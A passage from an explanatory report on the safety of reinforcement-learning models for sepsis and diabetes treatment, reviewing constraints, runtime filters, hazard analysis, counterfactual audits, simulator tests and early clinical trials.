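| Estimated value | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

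The changes removed more than three-quarters of the jumps, but the modified policy still made jumps in three times as many patients as clinicians did. Its estimated advantage over the clinicians also shrank by about three-quarters. Gentler treatment may be less effective, or the original advantage may never have existed. The estimates come from a fitted model of the patient, a method that gave far too optimistic results in earlier sepsis tests.

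The penalty also misses jumps from the lowest non-zero level (median 0.04) to the top level, because that change of 0.746 is just under the limit. The headline count leaves out such jumps too, although Jia and colleagues report that the modified doses were much smoother overall. They made both changes at once, so their experiment can't show which one helped. The penalty may have contributed little, because the training method needs gradual changes and the recommended dose changes in steps as the network learns.

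*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) reports the same fault, excessive doses and sudden changes, in a later sepsis model that used another algorithm. It also argues against capping doses at a fixed threshold, because patients differ in what they tolerate. Clinicians themselves made the maximum jump in dose for 57 of the test patients, some of whom may have needed it.

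### Limits on expected harm

A *constrained decision process* keeps the reward separate from one or more costs, such as hours of low oxygen. Developers then look for the policy that solves this problem:

maximise the expected total reward, subject to: expected total cost j ≤ limit j, for every cost j

One common technique subtracts λ × cost from the reward and raises λ for as long as the policy's cost exceeds the limit. A fixed penalty, like those the AI Clinician's developers added when they retrained it, works similarly but keeps λ constant, so a large enough reward can outweigh it.

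The limit applies to an average over patients, so it can permit rare but severe harm. Suppose the limit is half an hour of dangerously low oxygen per patient. One policy might cause half an hour in every patient, and another might cause 50 hours in one patient out of 100. Both policies meet the limit, but the second could kill that patient.

Counting dangerous episodes gives better protection. If patients average no more than 0.05 episodes each, at most 5% of them can have any. But a very long episode counts the same as a brief one.

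Discounting can weaken the limit further. With a discount factor of 0.9, a cost of 10 at the eighteenth step counts as only 1.7, so the policy can exceed the real limit late in a stay. *C2IQL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2025) identifies this inaccuracy as an obstacle for a constrained version of IQL and trains an extra model to recover the undiscounted cost.

### The claimed 78% reduction in mortality

In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) apply constraints to sepsis treatment with a method called OGSRL. Two of the constraints, based on medical knowledge, are that oxygen saturation should be at least 92% and urine output at least 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour. Another limits how often the policy goes outside the recorded data.

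A component called the guardian estimates how densely the records cover each combination of patient state and dose, and classifies the sparsest combinations as outside the data. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) discourages only unusual treatments, while the guardian also discourages unusual patient states, which can result from a series of individually common treatments.

The team used 18,923 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III and estimated mortality at 1.38% with OGSRL and 6.32% with standard care, a reduction of 78%. The published conference version repeats the claim. If the claim were true, better doses of fluid and vasopressor alone would prevent nearly four in five deaths.

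However, the estimate comes from a simulator. The policy chooses a dose for a simulated patient, and the simulator predicts the patient's next state from similar past cases. A patient counts as dead if the simulation reaches a death state before its time limit. OGSRL also trained its policy in a simulator of this kind. A policy can learn to exploit a simulator's errors, which will inflate its score on a test that shares those errors.

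The results fit this explanation. The table shows mortality estimates and the average change in vasopressor dose from one step to the next.

| Policy | Practised in a simulator | Estimated mortality | Average vasopressor change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | – | 6.32% | 4.34 |
| CQL | No | 4.86% | 4.18 |
| CQL with guardian | No | 5.53% | 3.13 |
| Guardian, no medical limits | Yes | 2.32% | 1.24 |
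| OGSRL (guardian and medical limits) | Yes | 1.38% | 4.34 |
| Medical limits, no guardian | Yes | no usable estimate | 50.5 |

The two very low mortality estimates are for policies that practised in the simulator. Adding the guardian to CQL raised its mortality estimate, so the guardian alone doesn't explain the low estimates. Practice might have made the policies better, but a test in the same kind of simulator can't show whether they improved or only learned to score well there.

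The comparison with standard care may set simulated mortality against recorded mortality. Yan and colleagues report how much each policy's mortality varied over five runs but give no variation for standard care, which suggests that its 6.32% mortality was recorded rather than simulated. If the simulator also underestimates deaths under the clinicians' own treatment, part of the reported reduction in mortality is simulator error. Running the clinicians' policy through the simulator would show how much.

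The 6.32% also seems to leave out later deaths. In a similar MIMIC-III group that Sun and Tang followed for up to 80 hours, 5.9% died, whereas studies with longer follow-up report much higher death rates. The 78% reduction is therefore not a credible estimate of lives saved.

In the last row of the table, the policy with medical limits but no guardian changed vasopressor doses about 12 times as much as clinicians did and almost never agreed with them. It still reduced the number of states with unsafe oxygen or urine output in the simulator. Constraints limit only the quantities they cover, and none of these covered erratic dosing.

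The team also proves that policies which meet the guardian's limit stay within the recorded data with high probability. The proof covers an idealised guardian, but the experiments used a faster approximation. The limit tests whether a treatment is familiar from the data rather than whether it helps patients, so a common but harmful treatment would satisfy it.

### Restrictions when the model is used

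Developers can also leave the trained model unchanged and restrict what it may recommend. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, did this for ventilator settings, using 1,118 intensive care admissions of Dutch patients with COVID-19. The model chose the oxygen concentration and the pressure kept in the lungs at the end of each breath (PEEP). Too little of either can deprive the organs of oxygen. Too much oxygen is toxic, and too much pressure can reduce blood flow from the heart.

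The restriction lets the policy raise or lower the current ventilator settings by at most one level. The policy can advise stopping ventilation only from certain settings. If the patient is not on a ventilator, any recommendation is allowed.

This rule prevents abrupt changes but not a steady move in the wrong direction. The model makes a decision every hour and has four pressure levels, so it can go from the lowest to the highest in three hours. The rule can also block a change that the patient needs. Roggeveen and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor can raise both settings sharply when a patient deteriorates, but the restricted policy can't recommend doing so.

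When a restriction is imposed only after training, the model's Q-values still assume that the policy will be free to choose the best treatment at the next step. Low pressure may look harmless now because the Q-values assume it can be raised by three levels an hour later, which the restriction forbids. BCQ avoids this mismatch by using the same shortened list of treatments in training and in use.

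Researchers trained 69,120 models and derived a restricted and an unrestricted policy from each. Of the 138,240 policies, 17,182 passed a first off-policy evaluation. The researchers then re-evaluated those policies using different weights for short-term and final rewards, and 44% failed. One model whose policies scored in the top tenth still had an unexplained bias against a particular combination of pressure and oxygen. The researchers didn't measure how many harmful recommendations the restriction blocked.

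Zhang and Mi (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, measured how often a filter stopped rule violations. They trained a constrained version of IQL with four rules drawn from the 2021 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines. A runtime filter then checked each recommendation against guidelines before it took effect. Training alone left a violation rate of 22.88%, the lowest of the methods they compared. The filter lowered it to 0.41%, a 98% reduction, although their abstract gives 97.2%.

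The filter changed about 21% of decisions. A stay in the test environment lasts about nine steps, so if the changes were independent, roughly nine in ten patients would get at least one treatment the learned policy had not chosen. An evaluation of the learned policy alone would therefore describe a treatment plan that few patients would receive in full.

The test environment was the ICU-Sepsis benchmark, where random doses do as well as clinicians, so the test can't show whether the filter helps patients. The constrained policy's survival rate was 78.4%, about the same as for random doses. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), who present the benchmark in *ICU-Sepsis*, warn against using it to guide medical practice. The fall in violations is good evidence that the filter enforces its rules, but judging whether those rules save lives requires medical evidence.

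In diabetes and sepsis, Nambiar and colleagues also enforce hard limits when the model is used. Such filters have a practical advantage because a hospital can read and change a written rule without retraining the model.

### Dead ends

Some methods are designed to identify high-risk states and treatments rather than choose the best treatment. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) define a *medical dead end* as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. Their principle, *treatment security*, requires a policy to avoid a treatment in proportion to its chance of leading to a dead end. If that chance is 80%, the policy should choose the treatment no more than 20% of the time.

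Q-learning can search for dead ends if the only reward is −1 for death and future rewards are not discounted. The highest Q-value in a state is then the negative of the lowest achievable risk of death. If that value is close to −1, death is likely whatever the treatment, and the state looks like a dead end. The model can flag treatments that lead to such states without ranking all the others.

Fatemi and colleagues found such states in records of patients with sepsis, whose clinicians sometimes chose treatments that differed from those the method classified as secure. *Safety-aware explainable deep reinforcement learning for nephrotoxic medication management in critical care* (2026) applies the idea to drugs that can damage the kidneys. Its model warns clinicians when a patient's condition passes a danger threshold and advises against high-risk drugs.

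Patient records can't prove that a state is hopeless, because they contain only the treatments that clinicians tried. If doctors usually stop treatment in some state, nearly all of those patients will die and the state will look like a dead end, even if continued treatment would have saved some of them. Using a dead-end prediction to justify withdrawing care would then make the prediction come true. It is safer to use the prediction as a warning to avoid a treatment or to examine the patient sooner.

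### Deferring to clinicians

A model can also decline to give advice. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) does this for antibiotics by adding "defer" to the list of actions. Deferring earns the reward of the doctor's own choice plus a bonus, λ. Suppose the doctor's choice would earn 0.80 and the model's 0.85. The model defers if the bonus is 0.10 but gives advice if it is 0.02. A higher bonus limits advice to cases where doctors are more likely to err, which spares them unnecessary alerts.

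The calculation requires knowing how each patient would have fared on each antibiotic. In sepsis, nobody knows how a patient would have fared on another dose, so a model has to estimate both sides of the comparison.

When treatment has several stages, the timing of deferral also matters. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) compares the expected result of deferring to a clinician now with that of waiting until the next step. A method that considers only the immediate decision would miss cases where the model is confident about the next dose but uncertain about its later effects. The paper's method also breaks down the long-term uncertainty to explain why it defers.

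There is good reason for a model to defer to clinicians even when its estimates favour its own policy. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) points out that clinicians' behaviour is usually modelled as a random choice of treatment, at the recorded frequencies, for all patients in the same state. A doctor who knows more about the patients than the state includes can match treatments to them and do better than this assumption predicts. Deferral still depends on the model's uncertainty estimates reflecting what it doesn't know. Confounded estimates can look precise, and the model will then recommend a treatment when it should defer.

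### What each safeguard stops

The table compares the safeguards on five kinds of harmful recommendation.

| Harmful recommendation | Conservative training | Limit on dose changes | Limit on expected harm | Filter during use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare dose that looks good by chance | Usually stops it | Stops it only if the change is large | Reduces it if leaving the data counts as a cost | Stops it if a rule forbids it |
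| Sudden vasopressor jump | Stops it if clinicians rarely made it in that state | Stops it if the limit is strict | Reduces it if jumps count as a cost | Stops it if a rule forbids it |
| Gradual rise to an excessive dose | Stops it if clinicians rarely went that high | Only slows it | Reduces it if the dose counts as a cost | Stops it if a rule sets a maximum |
| Leaving low blood pressure untreated, as clinicians often did | Can reinforce it | Can delay treatment | Reduces it if low pressure counts as a cost | Stops it if a rule requires treatment |
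| Harm that nobody anticipated | Sometimes stops it, if clinicians avoided it | Rarely stops it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |

Of the four safeguards, only conservative training draws on clinicians' unwritten caution, but it also reproduces their bad habits. Written rules can correct the habits that someone has noticed. A combination of safeguards therefore covers more than any single one, and OGSRL and the two-stage sepsis framework both use a combination.

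Combined safeguards can also conflict. In the vasopressor example, BCQ with a threshold of 0.5 leaves "no vasopressor" as the only option. If the patient's blood pressure is dangerously low and a filter forbids withholding the drug, no permitted treatment remains. Developers need to decide in advance what the software does in this case. Handing the decision to the clinician is safer than letting the software choose the dose that breaks the limits least.

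## Which tests expose dangerous recommendations before patients are involved?

A runtime filter blocks only the recommendations that someone thought to forbid. Safety engineers therefore start by naming a *hazard*, a situation that could injure a patient if nothing controls it. They trace the hazard to a requirement on the model, test that requirement and keep the evidence. Other tests can find dangers that nobody has listed. A team can alter patients' records and see how the recommended doses change, compare predicted courses of illness with real ones, or test the model's treatments on virtual patients.

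### From a hazard to a requirement

The University of York's method for this work is AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide it into six stages that run alongside development:

1. Decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the model has to meet.
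2. Translate them into requirements that engineers can test on the model.
3. Collect and check the data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it against the requirements.
6. Integrate it into the wider system and test it there.

Each stage ends with a written argument and its evidence. Together these form a *safety case*, a justification for considering the system safe for a particular use in a particular setting. If a test fails, the team may have to return to any earlier stage, including the requirements.

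For a cancer-screening model, a stage 2 requirement might be a minimum rate of correct detections and a maximum rate of false alarms. Requirements for treatment policies are harder to specify, and AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to RL and argues that requirements should cover sequences of actions, because a single action is hard to classify as safe or unsafe. In its example, a simulated delivery vehicle may spend no more than 20 time steps in danger zones during a trip. A clinical version might limit the total hours a patient spends with very low blood pressure.

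AMLAS starts from the system's safety requirements and assumes they are correct. Writing those requirements is the hardest part in sepsis, where doctors disagree about doses.

*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) shows how a team can derive these tests. Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers first drew the clinical workflow. In it, a doctor chooses a dose, sees the model's recommendation and makes the final decision, and then a nurse gives the drug. Because the doctor chooses first, a later study can measure how much the model changes doctors' decisions.

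The team then went through the workflow with five guidewords: omission, commission (doing something unintended), early, late and incorrect. For vasopressors, this produced six hazards:

- no drug when the patient needs one
- a drug the patient doesn't need
- the wrong drug
- the wrong dose
- a sudden change of dose
- a delay

They set "early" aside because researchers are still studying whether earlier vasopressors help.

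For a sudden change of dose alone, they listed 19 possible causes. Five lie in the model's design, such as an incomplete patient state or a crude reward. The rest include a kinked line, a failed pump, a nurse's miscalculation, another patient's data in the system, and a doctor who trusts the computer too readily. Tests of the model can address only some of these, so a hospital could install a well-tested model and still harm patients because of failures outside the model.

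Each of the five design causes became a requirement, under a main requirement that sudden changes in recommended dose be "close to clinician practice". After the redesign described earlier, 8% of test patients still had a maximum jump, compared with 3% for clinicians, and Jia and colleagues judged the requirement met. But they did not define "close to" numerically, and the redesigned model would have failed if they had set a limit of, say, 4% beforehand. AMLAS calls for explicit acceptance criteria, which can be a threshold relative to current performance.

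Their safety case is also unfinished. It marks the argument about fluids and the arguments about the other five vasopressor hazards as still to be developed, so a regulator or hospital can see which hazards still need to be addressed.

### Four dangerous scenarios

The AI Clinician's developers applied AMLAS to their own model, with help from York. Clinicians on the team defined four scenarios in which a dose would almost certainly be too low or too high. Two use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. All pressures in the table are in mm Hg.

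| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe treatment | Data points with this condition | Clinicians gave the unsafe treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 54% |
| B | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C | Mean arterial pressure 55 or less, central venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
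| D | Mean arterial pressure 75 or more, central venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres of excess fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid per hour | 9,409 | 37% |

Festor and colleagues then counted unsafe decisions in the MIMIC-III training data. The original AI Clinician made significantly fewer than the human clinicians in scenarios A, B and D, but did not differ significantly from them in C. They repeated the comparison over a range of blood pressure thresholds. Their significance test treats every data point as independent, although each patient contributes many, so the p-values overstate the evidence.

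Next, they subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a clinician's recorded decision matched one of the four scenarios, then retrained the model with Q-learning.

| Decision-maker | Unsafe decisions (out of 984,269) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.18% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.92% |

The retrained model made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians, but only 6% fewer than the original model. (The clinicians' counts for the four scenarios add up to 22,489. Either some decisions matched two scenarios or one of the figures is a misprint.)

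This is a small improvement for a model trained specifically to avoid these four mistakes. At most about 158,000 data points met any of the four conditions, so the retrained model still chose the unsafe treatment roughly one time in eight when it could. A large enough survival reward can still outweigh the penalty, and the model gives a single recommendation to each patient group, which can include people on both sides of a blood pressure threshold. A runtime filter with the same four rules would have blocked all of these recommendations. The counts come from the training data, so they don't show how often the model would make these mistakes with new patients.

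Some of the clinicians' "unsafe" decisions were probably right. In scenario A, clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate, so they may have tolerated it in people who were otherwise fairly well. Some dying patients also remained in the data despite the team's efforts to exclude them. The clinicians' total is therefore a poor benchmark. A doctor may have had a good reason that isn't in the database, but the same recommendation from the model, without that information, would be right only by luck.

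The four scenarios also leave out many hazards. Festor and colleagues mention one, giving rapid fluids to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs, which a finished system would have to cover. The University of York article on the project compares the four scenarios to a self-driving car reversing into a wall. A car that never does this is safer but could still crash in many other ways.

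The size of the penalty is another weak point. The team arrived at 30 points by trial and error, looking for an amount large enough to change the policy. They suggest tuning the penalty for each scenario to balance safety against performance, but developers would have to judge performance by off-policy evaluation, and the estimates in this study are hard to believe. The median was 99.5 for the original model, 90 for the retrained model and 0 for the clinicians. If the rewards were still +100 for survival and −100 for death, 99.5 would mean about one death in 400 patients, or even fewer with discounting. A value of 0 would mean that half of the clinicians' patients died, whereas mortality was 21% in the MIMIC-III sepsis group that Gottesman and colleagues studied.

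The paper concludes from these estimates that the safety constraints reduce performance only slightly. Even if the estimates were accurate, the two models' values wouldn't be comparable, because the retrained model's reward includes the penalties. The counts of unsafe decisions are better evidence because they don't depend on estimates of what would have happened to patients.

### Changing one measurement and watching the dose

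A model may recommend less treatment as patients get worse, an error that a list of forbidden doses can't detect. Ren and Liao test for it with a *counterfactual clinical audit*, in which they edit patients' records and check whether the recommended doses change as the guidelines require.

One audit covered two models trained on MIMIC-III. MedDT learned to copy clinicians' doses, using the patient's measurements and earlier doses. HCT-RL did not use earlier doses as an input and was trained with a conservative Q-learning (CQL) penalty. MedDT was better by the usual measures. Its doses were much closer to the clinicians' (a mean squared error of 0.0098, compared with 0.0742), and its fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimate was slightly higher (65.3, compared with 63.4).

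The first audit adds random noise to creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, and leaves blood pressure and related measurements unchanged. The doses should hardly change. The second sets lactate to each of 15 levels. Lactate tends to build up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen, and guidelines recommend using it to guide treatment, so higher lactate should lead to more treatment. The third is the blood pressure test described earlier, in which the vasopressor dose should rise faster if heart rate and lactate also rise.

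| Audit | MedDT, MIMIC-III | HCT-RL, MIMIC-III | MedDT, MIMIC-IV | HCT-RL, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in dose when creatinine is noisy | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.003 |
| Rank correlation between lactate and treatment | −0.67 | +1.00 | not tested | not tested |
| Extra vasopressor response when other signs of shock are present | about zero | positive | negative | positive |

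As lactate rose, MedDT's average treatment fell to about 15% below its starting level, then partly recovered at the most extreme values. HCT-RL's treatment rose steadily, by about 10%. The measure combines fluid and vasopressor doses, so it doesn't show which of the two MedDT reduced.

Ren and Liao attribute MedDT's behaviour to end-of-life care. Patients with very high lactate are often dying, and when doctors and families decide to stop aggressive treatment, the vasopressor dose goes down. The database doesn't label these decisions. A model that copies clinicians can therefore learn that very high lactate calls for less treatment, and then recommend withdrawing support from a patient whom doctors are trying to save. Ren and Liao call this *toxic mimicry*. Accurate copying improves the usual scores, so a model with this flaw can still score well.

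The explanation is plausible but unproven. A direct test would remove patients who had moved to comfort care, retrain MedDT and repeat the lactate audit. The comparison with HCT-RL can't confirm or rule it out, because the two models differ in their inputs, their training goal and their use of CQL. The lactate result also comes from only one training run per model. Nobody ran the lactate audit on MIMIC-IV, so the main finding comes from a single dataset, although MedDT's weaker response to severe shock on MIMIC-IV is consistent with it.

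Altering one variable can also produce unrealistic patient data. The lactate audit raises lactate to as much as five standard deviations above average and holds it there for 24 hours, leaving every other measurement unchanged. A real patient with lactate that high would usually also have abnormal blood acidity and failing organs. The training data probably include no such combination, so the model's response is an extrapolation. Ren and Liao acknowledge that their edits assume measurements can vary independently.

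This objection doesn't refute the MedDT result, because treatment was already falling at moderate to high lactate levels. The third audit is more realistic because it changes three measurements together. Developers could go further by keeping each edit within the range found in similar patients, or by comparing real patients who differ mainly in lactate.

Reviewers should also look at the dose curves themselves, because the pass marks can mislead. A rank correlation of +1.00 means only that treatment rose at every step, whether the total rise was 0.1% or 10%. The summary score for the third audit compares the steepness of two dose curves but not their direction, so a model that withdrew vasopressor faster in severe shock could also pass. Creatinine is a questionable choice for the first audit, because doctors may reasonably give less fluid to someone whose kidneys are failing.

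None of the audits checks whether doses are too high overall. This matters for HCT-RL because Lu and colleagues found that leaving past treatment out of the state made their sepsis models overtreat nearly everyone. A model with that fault could pass all three audits if its doses rose in the right places. Ren and Liao describe the audit as a screen that a safe policy must pass, and they say that policies that pass still need testing in patients.

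### Reading whole patient courses

Clinicians can find faults that nobody wrote a rule for, but they can't read thousands of cases. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) propose a way to choose the few cases most likely to reveal a problem. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, using 20,090 MIMIC-III admissions. This type of model estimates how patients move from one state to the next, so it can predict how a patient's illness would progress under its own policy. Reviewers compare these predictions with the patient's actual course and medical notes.

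The method selects cases where the policy recommends much more aggressive treatment than clinicians usually gave, and cases where the model predicts a far better outcome than the patient had.

The first patient examined had just had heart bypass surgery and was recovering well. About 12 hours into her stay, scans showed signs of fluid in her lungs, and her doctors later gave her drugs to remove it. At 20 hours, the policy recommended a vasopressor and 848 mL of fluid over four hours. Clinicians treating patients in the same state had most often given 30 mL and no vasopressor.

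The policy recommended the aggressive treatment because all six patients who had received it in that state in the training data survived, while 13 of the 161 who received the usual treatment (8%) died. But six patients are too few to show that the aggressive treatment is safer. If it carried the same risk as the usual treatment, all six would still survive about 60% of the time. The AI Clinician's rule of discarding treatments given fewer than five times did not exclude this one, which had been given six times.

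The second patient had advanced lung cancer and pneumonia, and died after he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care. In all five courses the model predicted for him, he survived for 90 days with little fluid or vasopressor. The patient state didn't include his cancer, which no dose of either drug could have cured.

His case also shows a gap in the usual method of excluding patients whose treatment was withdrawn. The code removes patients who had received vasopressors, were off them when the data window closed, and died within 24 hours of that time. This man moved to comfort care 12 days after his window closed, so he stayed in the data and counted as a failure of the treatment he had received in his first days.

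Because two patients are too few to judge a model, Ji and colleagues checked whether the same faults were common. They examined the 100 states where clinicians had most rarely chosen the treatment the policy recommended. On average, the records for each state contained 6.4 examples of the recommended treatment and 154.5 of the most common one. The most common treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended one in 87, including a large dose in 49. The 100 states account for about a quarter of the training data.

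The model also predicted implausible discharges. Among predicted stays that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% ended with the patient still on a vasopressor, compared with 4.9% of such stays in the training data. Doctors would normally wean a patient off the drug and watch for problems before discharge.

The problem arose partly because the data-preparation code cuts every record off after 20 four-hour steps and assigns the 90-day outcome as if the stay had ended there. Some patients were still seriously ill and on vasopressors at that point. The model can't represent this fixed cutoff, so it predicts too many endings at earlier steps. Off-policy evaluation on the same prepared data would be unlikely to reveal this, but a clinician notices at once when a patient leaves intensive care four hours after starting a vasopressor.

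Trajectory review depends on the judgement of reviewers who know how the real patient fared, and this knowledge can make the doctors' choices look wiser than they were. Because the cases are selected for being extreme, the share of bad recommendations among them cannot be used to estimate the overall share. The method is most useful for identifying possible faults, which the team can then count across the whole dataset.

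### Testing in simulators

A simulator lets developers measure the consequences of a policy's recommendations without risk to anyone. In their simulated insulin trial, Frost and colleagues found that binned data led to harm that evaluation on the records had missed. But the quality of the test depends on the quality of the virtual patients. Imrie and colleagues require a simulator to reproduce real dynamics, cover the conditions in which the model will be used, and supply data in the form that the deployed model will receive.

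The last of these conditions is easy to neglect. Many simulators give every virtual patient the same physiology and report every measurement perfectly. Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DTR-Bench*, tested how much this matters in four simulators. They first let the patients' responses to treatment vary, then added errors to the measurements, then removed some measurements. The table gives average rewards for double deep Q-learning, one of the algorithms tested. Higher is better, and each row has its own scale.

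| Simulator | Original version | Patients vary | With measurement errors | With missing data too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 370.6 | 170.0 | 134.4 | 132.0 |
| Chemotherapy and radiotherapy | 86.9 | 132.8 | 126.4 | 115.3 |
| Sepsis | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Type 1 diabetes | 105.3 | −151.9 | −156.9 | −152.6 |

In the diabetes simulator, no algorithm earned a positive reward once patients varied, although several had done well without this variation. A developer who tested only the original version would have had no warning. However, at least one algorithm did better in the combined cancer simulator when patients varied. Luo and colleagues trained their algorithms by trial and error inside the simulators, so the results don't show how a policy learned from old records would perform.

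Their sepsis simulator has the same three on-off treatments as the one Tang and Wiens used, and is much simpler than a real ward. Its creator set the probabilities from experience. For example, a vasopressor raises low blood pressure to normal 70% of the time in patients without diabetes. A patient dies when at least three of four vital signs are abnormal, and goes home when all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. The simulator has no fluids or doses, so it can't test for fluid overload or a sudden jump in vasopressor dose.

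Other simulators learn their behaviour from hospital records. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) combines simple equations for the body's responses with a neural network trained on MIMIC-III, and builds a separate simulator for each patient. The benchmark allows irregular gaps between decisions and reports effectiveness and safety separately. For sepsis, it measures effectiveness by the SOFA organ failure score and safety by the share of time with lactate below 4 mmol/L.

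Average SOFA score and time with lactate in the safe range can favor different policies. When policies could choose the time of the next decision, one trained on groups of similar patients had a lower average SOFA score than one trained on all patients (7.16 compared with 7.45), but it kept lactate in the safe range for slightly less time (88.4% compared with 89.4%). These differences are small relative to the variation between patients, and the team trained each policy only once.

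A safety measure can also miss the danger of overtreatment. For patients with low blood pressure, *MedGym* sets a target of 65 to 80 mm Hg but counts any pressure of at least 65 as safe, so a policy that gave everyone too much vasopressor could get a perfect safety score. One policy with an average pressure of 81, above the target range, scored as safe 77% of the time, while another that averaged 73, within the range, scored 62%.

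It is also unclear how closely the virtual patients resemble real ones. For one test patient, the normalised prediction error was 0.31 with a simulator fitted to that patient's own record, 0.78 with one fitted to similar patients and 0.85 with one fitted to all the training patients. On the usual definition, an error of 1 means the predictions are no better than always predicting the patient's average. Wang and colleagues tested their policies in the simulators fitted to individual patients, which had the smallest errors. But a patient's record contains only one course of treatment. The simulator's response to any other doses comes from its equations and neural network, and nobody can check it against what would have happened to that patient.

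A simulator learned from records can share the faults of a policy learned from the same records. Confounding can make virtual patients get worse when they receive a vasopressor, and gaps in the records mean that the simulated effects of rare treatments are guesses, as in the ICU-Sepsis benchmark. Simulators built from known physiology, like the one for diabetes, avoid some of these problems, but no model of sepsis is as trusted. If a sepsis policy fails in a simulator, developers have a specific fault to investigate, but a high simulated survival rate is weak evidence that real patients would live.

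## What has been shown with clinicians and patients?

Very few patients have received treatment recommended by an offline RL model. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies from 2016 to 2026, of which three included prospective human trials, treating 36 people in total. The trials tested insulin doses for type 2 diabetes, electrical brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and a training app for incontinence after prostate surgery. None concerned sepsis, and only the insulin trial involved choosing drug doses.

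The review covers only models that learn from existing records. RL has been tested in experiments for longer in areas where trial and error is less dangerous. Zhao points to HeartSteps, a series of phone-based studies that encourage physical activity. These studies helped establish the micro-randomised trial, in which software repeatedly decides at random whether to send each participant a prompt. These trials often measure an immediate response rather than lasting health. Zhao also cites a 2014 study of RL-controlled propofol anaesthesia in volunteers.

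### The usual order of evidence

Zhao describes an *evidence ladder* of six steps from a learned policy to routine care: formulating the problem, checking whether the records can answer it, estimating the policy's value, stress testing, prospective study, and monitoring after launch. Tests on old records and in simulators belong to the first four steps. Zhao recommends approaching a controlled trial in stages, as far as the risk permits.

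| Stage | What it can reveal that the stage before can't |
|---|---|
| Replay on old records | Doses that breach accepted care or that clinicians rarely gave |
| External validation | Dependence on one hospital's patients, habits or record-keeping |
| Silent trial | Late, missing or wrongly coded live data, and odd doses for today's patients |
| Advice to clinicians | Advice that clinicians ignore, misread or trust too much |
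| Randomised trial | Whether patients do better than they would have done without the model |

A silent trial can reveal faults that a replay of old records misses. Suppose a nurse takes a blood sample at 8:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 9:15. If the database lists the result under 8:00, a replay gives the model information that nobody had when choosing the 8:00 dose. In live use, the model would not have the result until 9:15.

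Patients in a silent trial still get their clinicians' treatment, so the trial never tests the model on the states its own doses would have led to. Comparing patients whose treatment happened to match the model's advice with the others doesn't solve this problem, because of confounding.

Good results at the early stages don't guarantee benefit. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, cite an alert system for acute kidney injury that performed well on old data but worsened outcomes when hospitals used it.

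### Insulin doses for 16 patients

The insulin trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, came closest to following these stages. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, a system trained on the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. One part of the system predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to insulin, and the other learns to choose doses by testing them against those predictions. The training also penalises doses that differ from the doctors' own and gives the lowest possible reward to any glucose reading below 3.9 mmol/L.

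Before treating anyone, the team compared the model with 15 doctors on 40 past patients. Three senior specialists set the reference doses without knowing who had proposed what. The model's doses differed from the reference doses by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for those with intermediate experience and 0.95 for senior ones. In cases from another hospital, specialists preferred the model's plan to the treating doctor's about 65% of the time. Both tests measure expert opinion, so they can't show how patients would have fared.

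The team then connected the system to a hospital's computers, and doctors reviewed 40 of its plans for 20 current patients. The doctors used the plans they accepted, so this was not a silent trial. In a repeat review at least two weeks later, they adopted 77.5% of the plans.

In the trial, 16 patients received the model's doses for up to five days. A doctor checked the doses twice a day and could reject them. Patients ate standard meals and kept their other diabetes drugs unchanged. The trial excluded people with acute complications of diabetes, pregnant women and anyone awaiting surgery.

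Doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Between the first and last 24 hours, mean glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below the range stayed at just over 1%, and no patient had a severe episode of low glucose.

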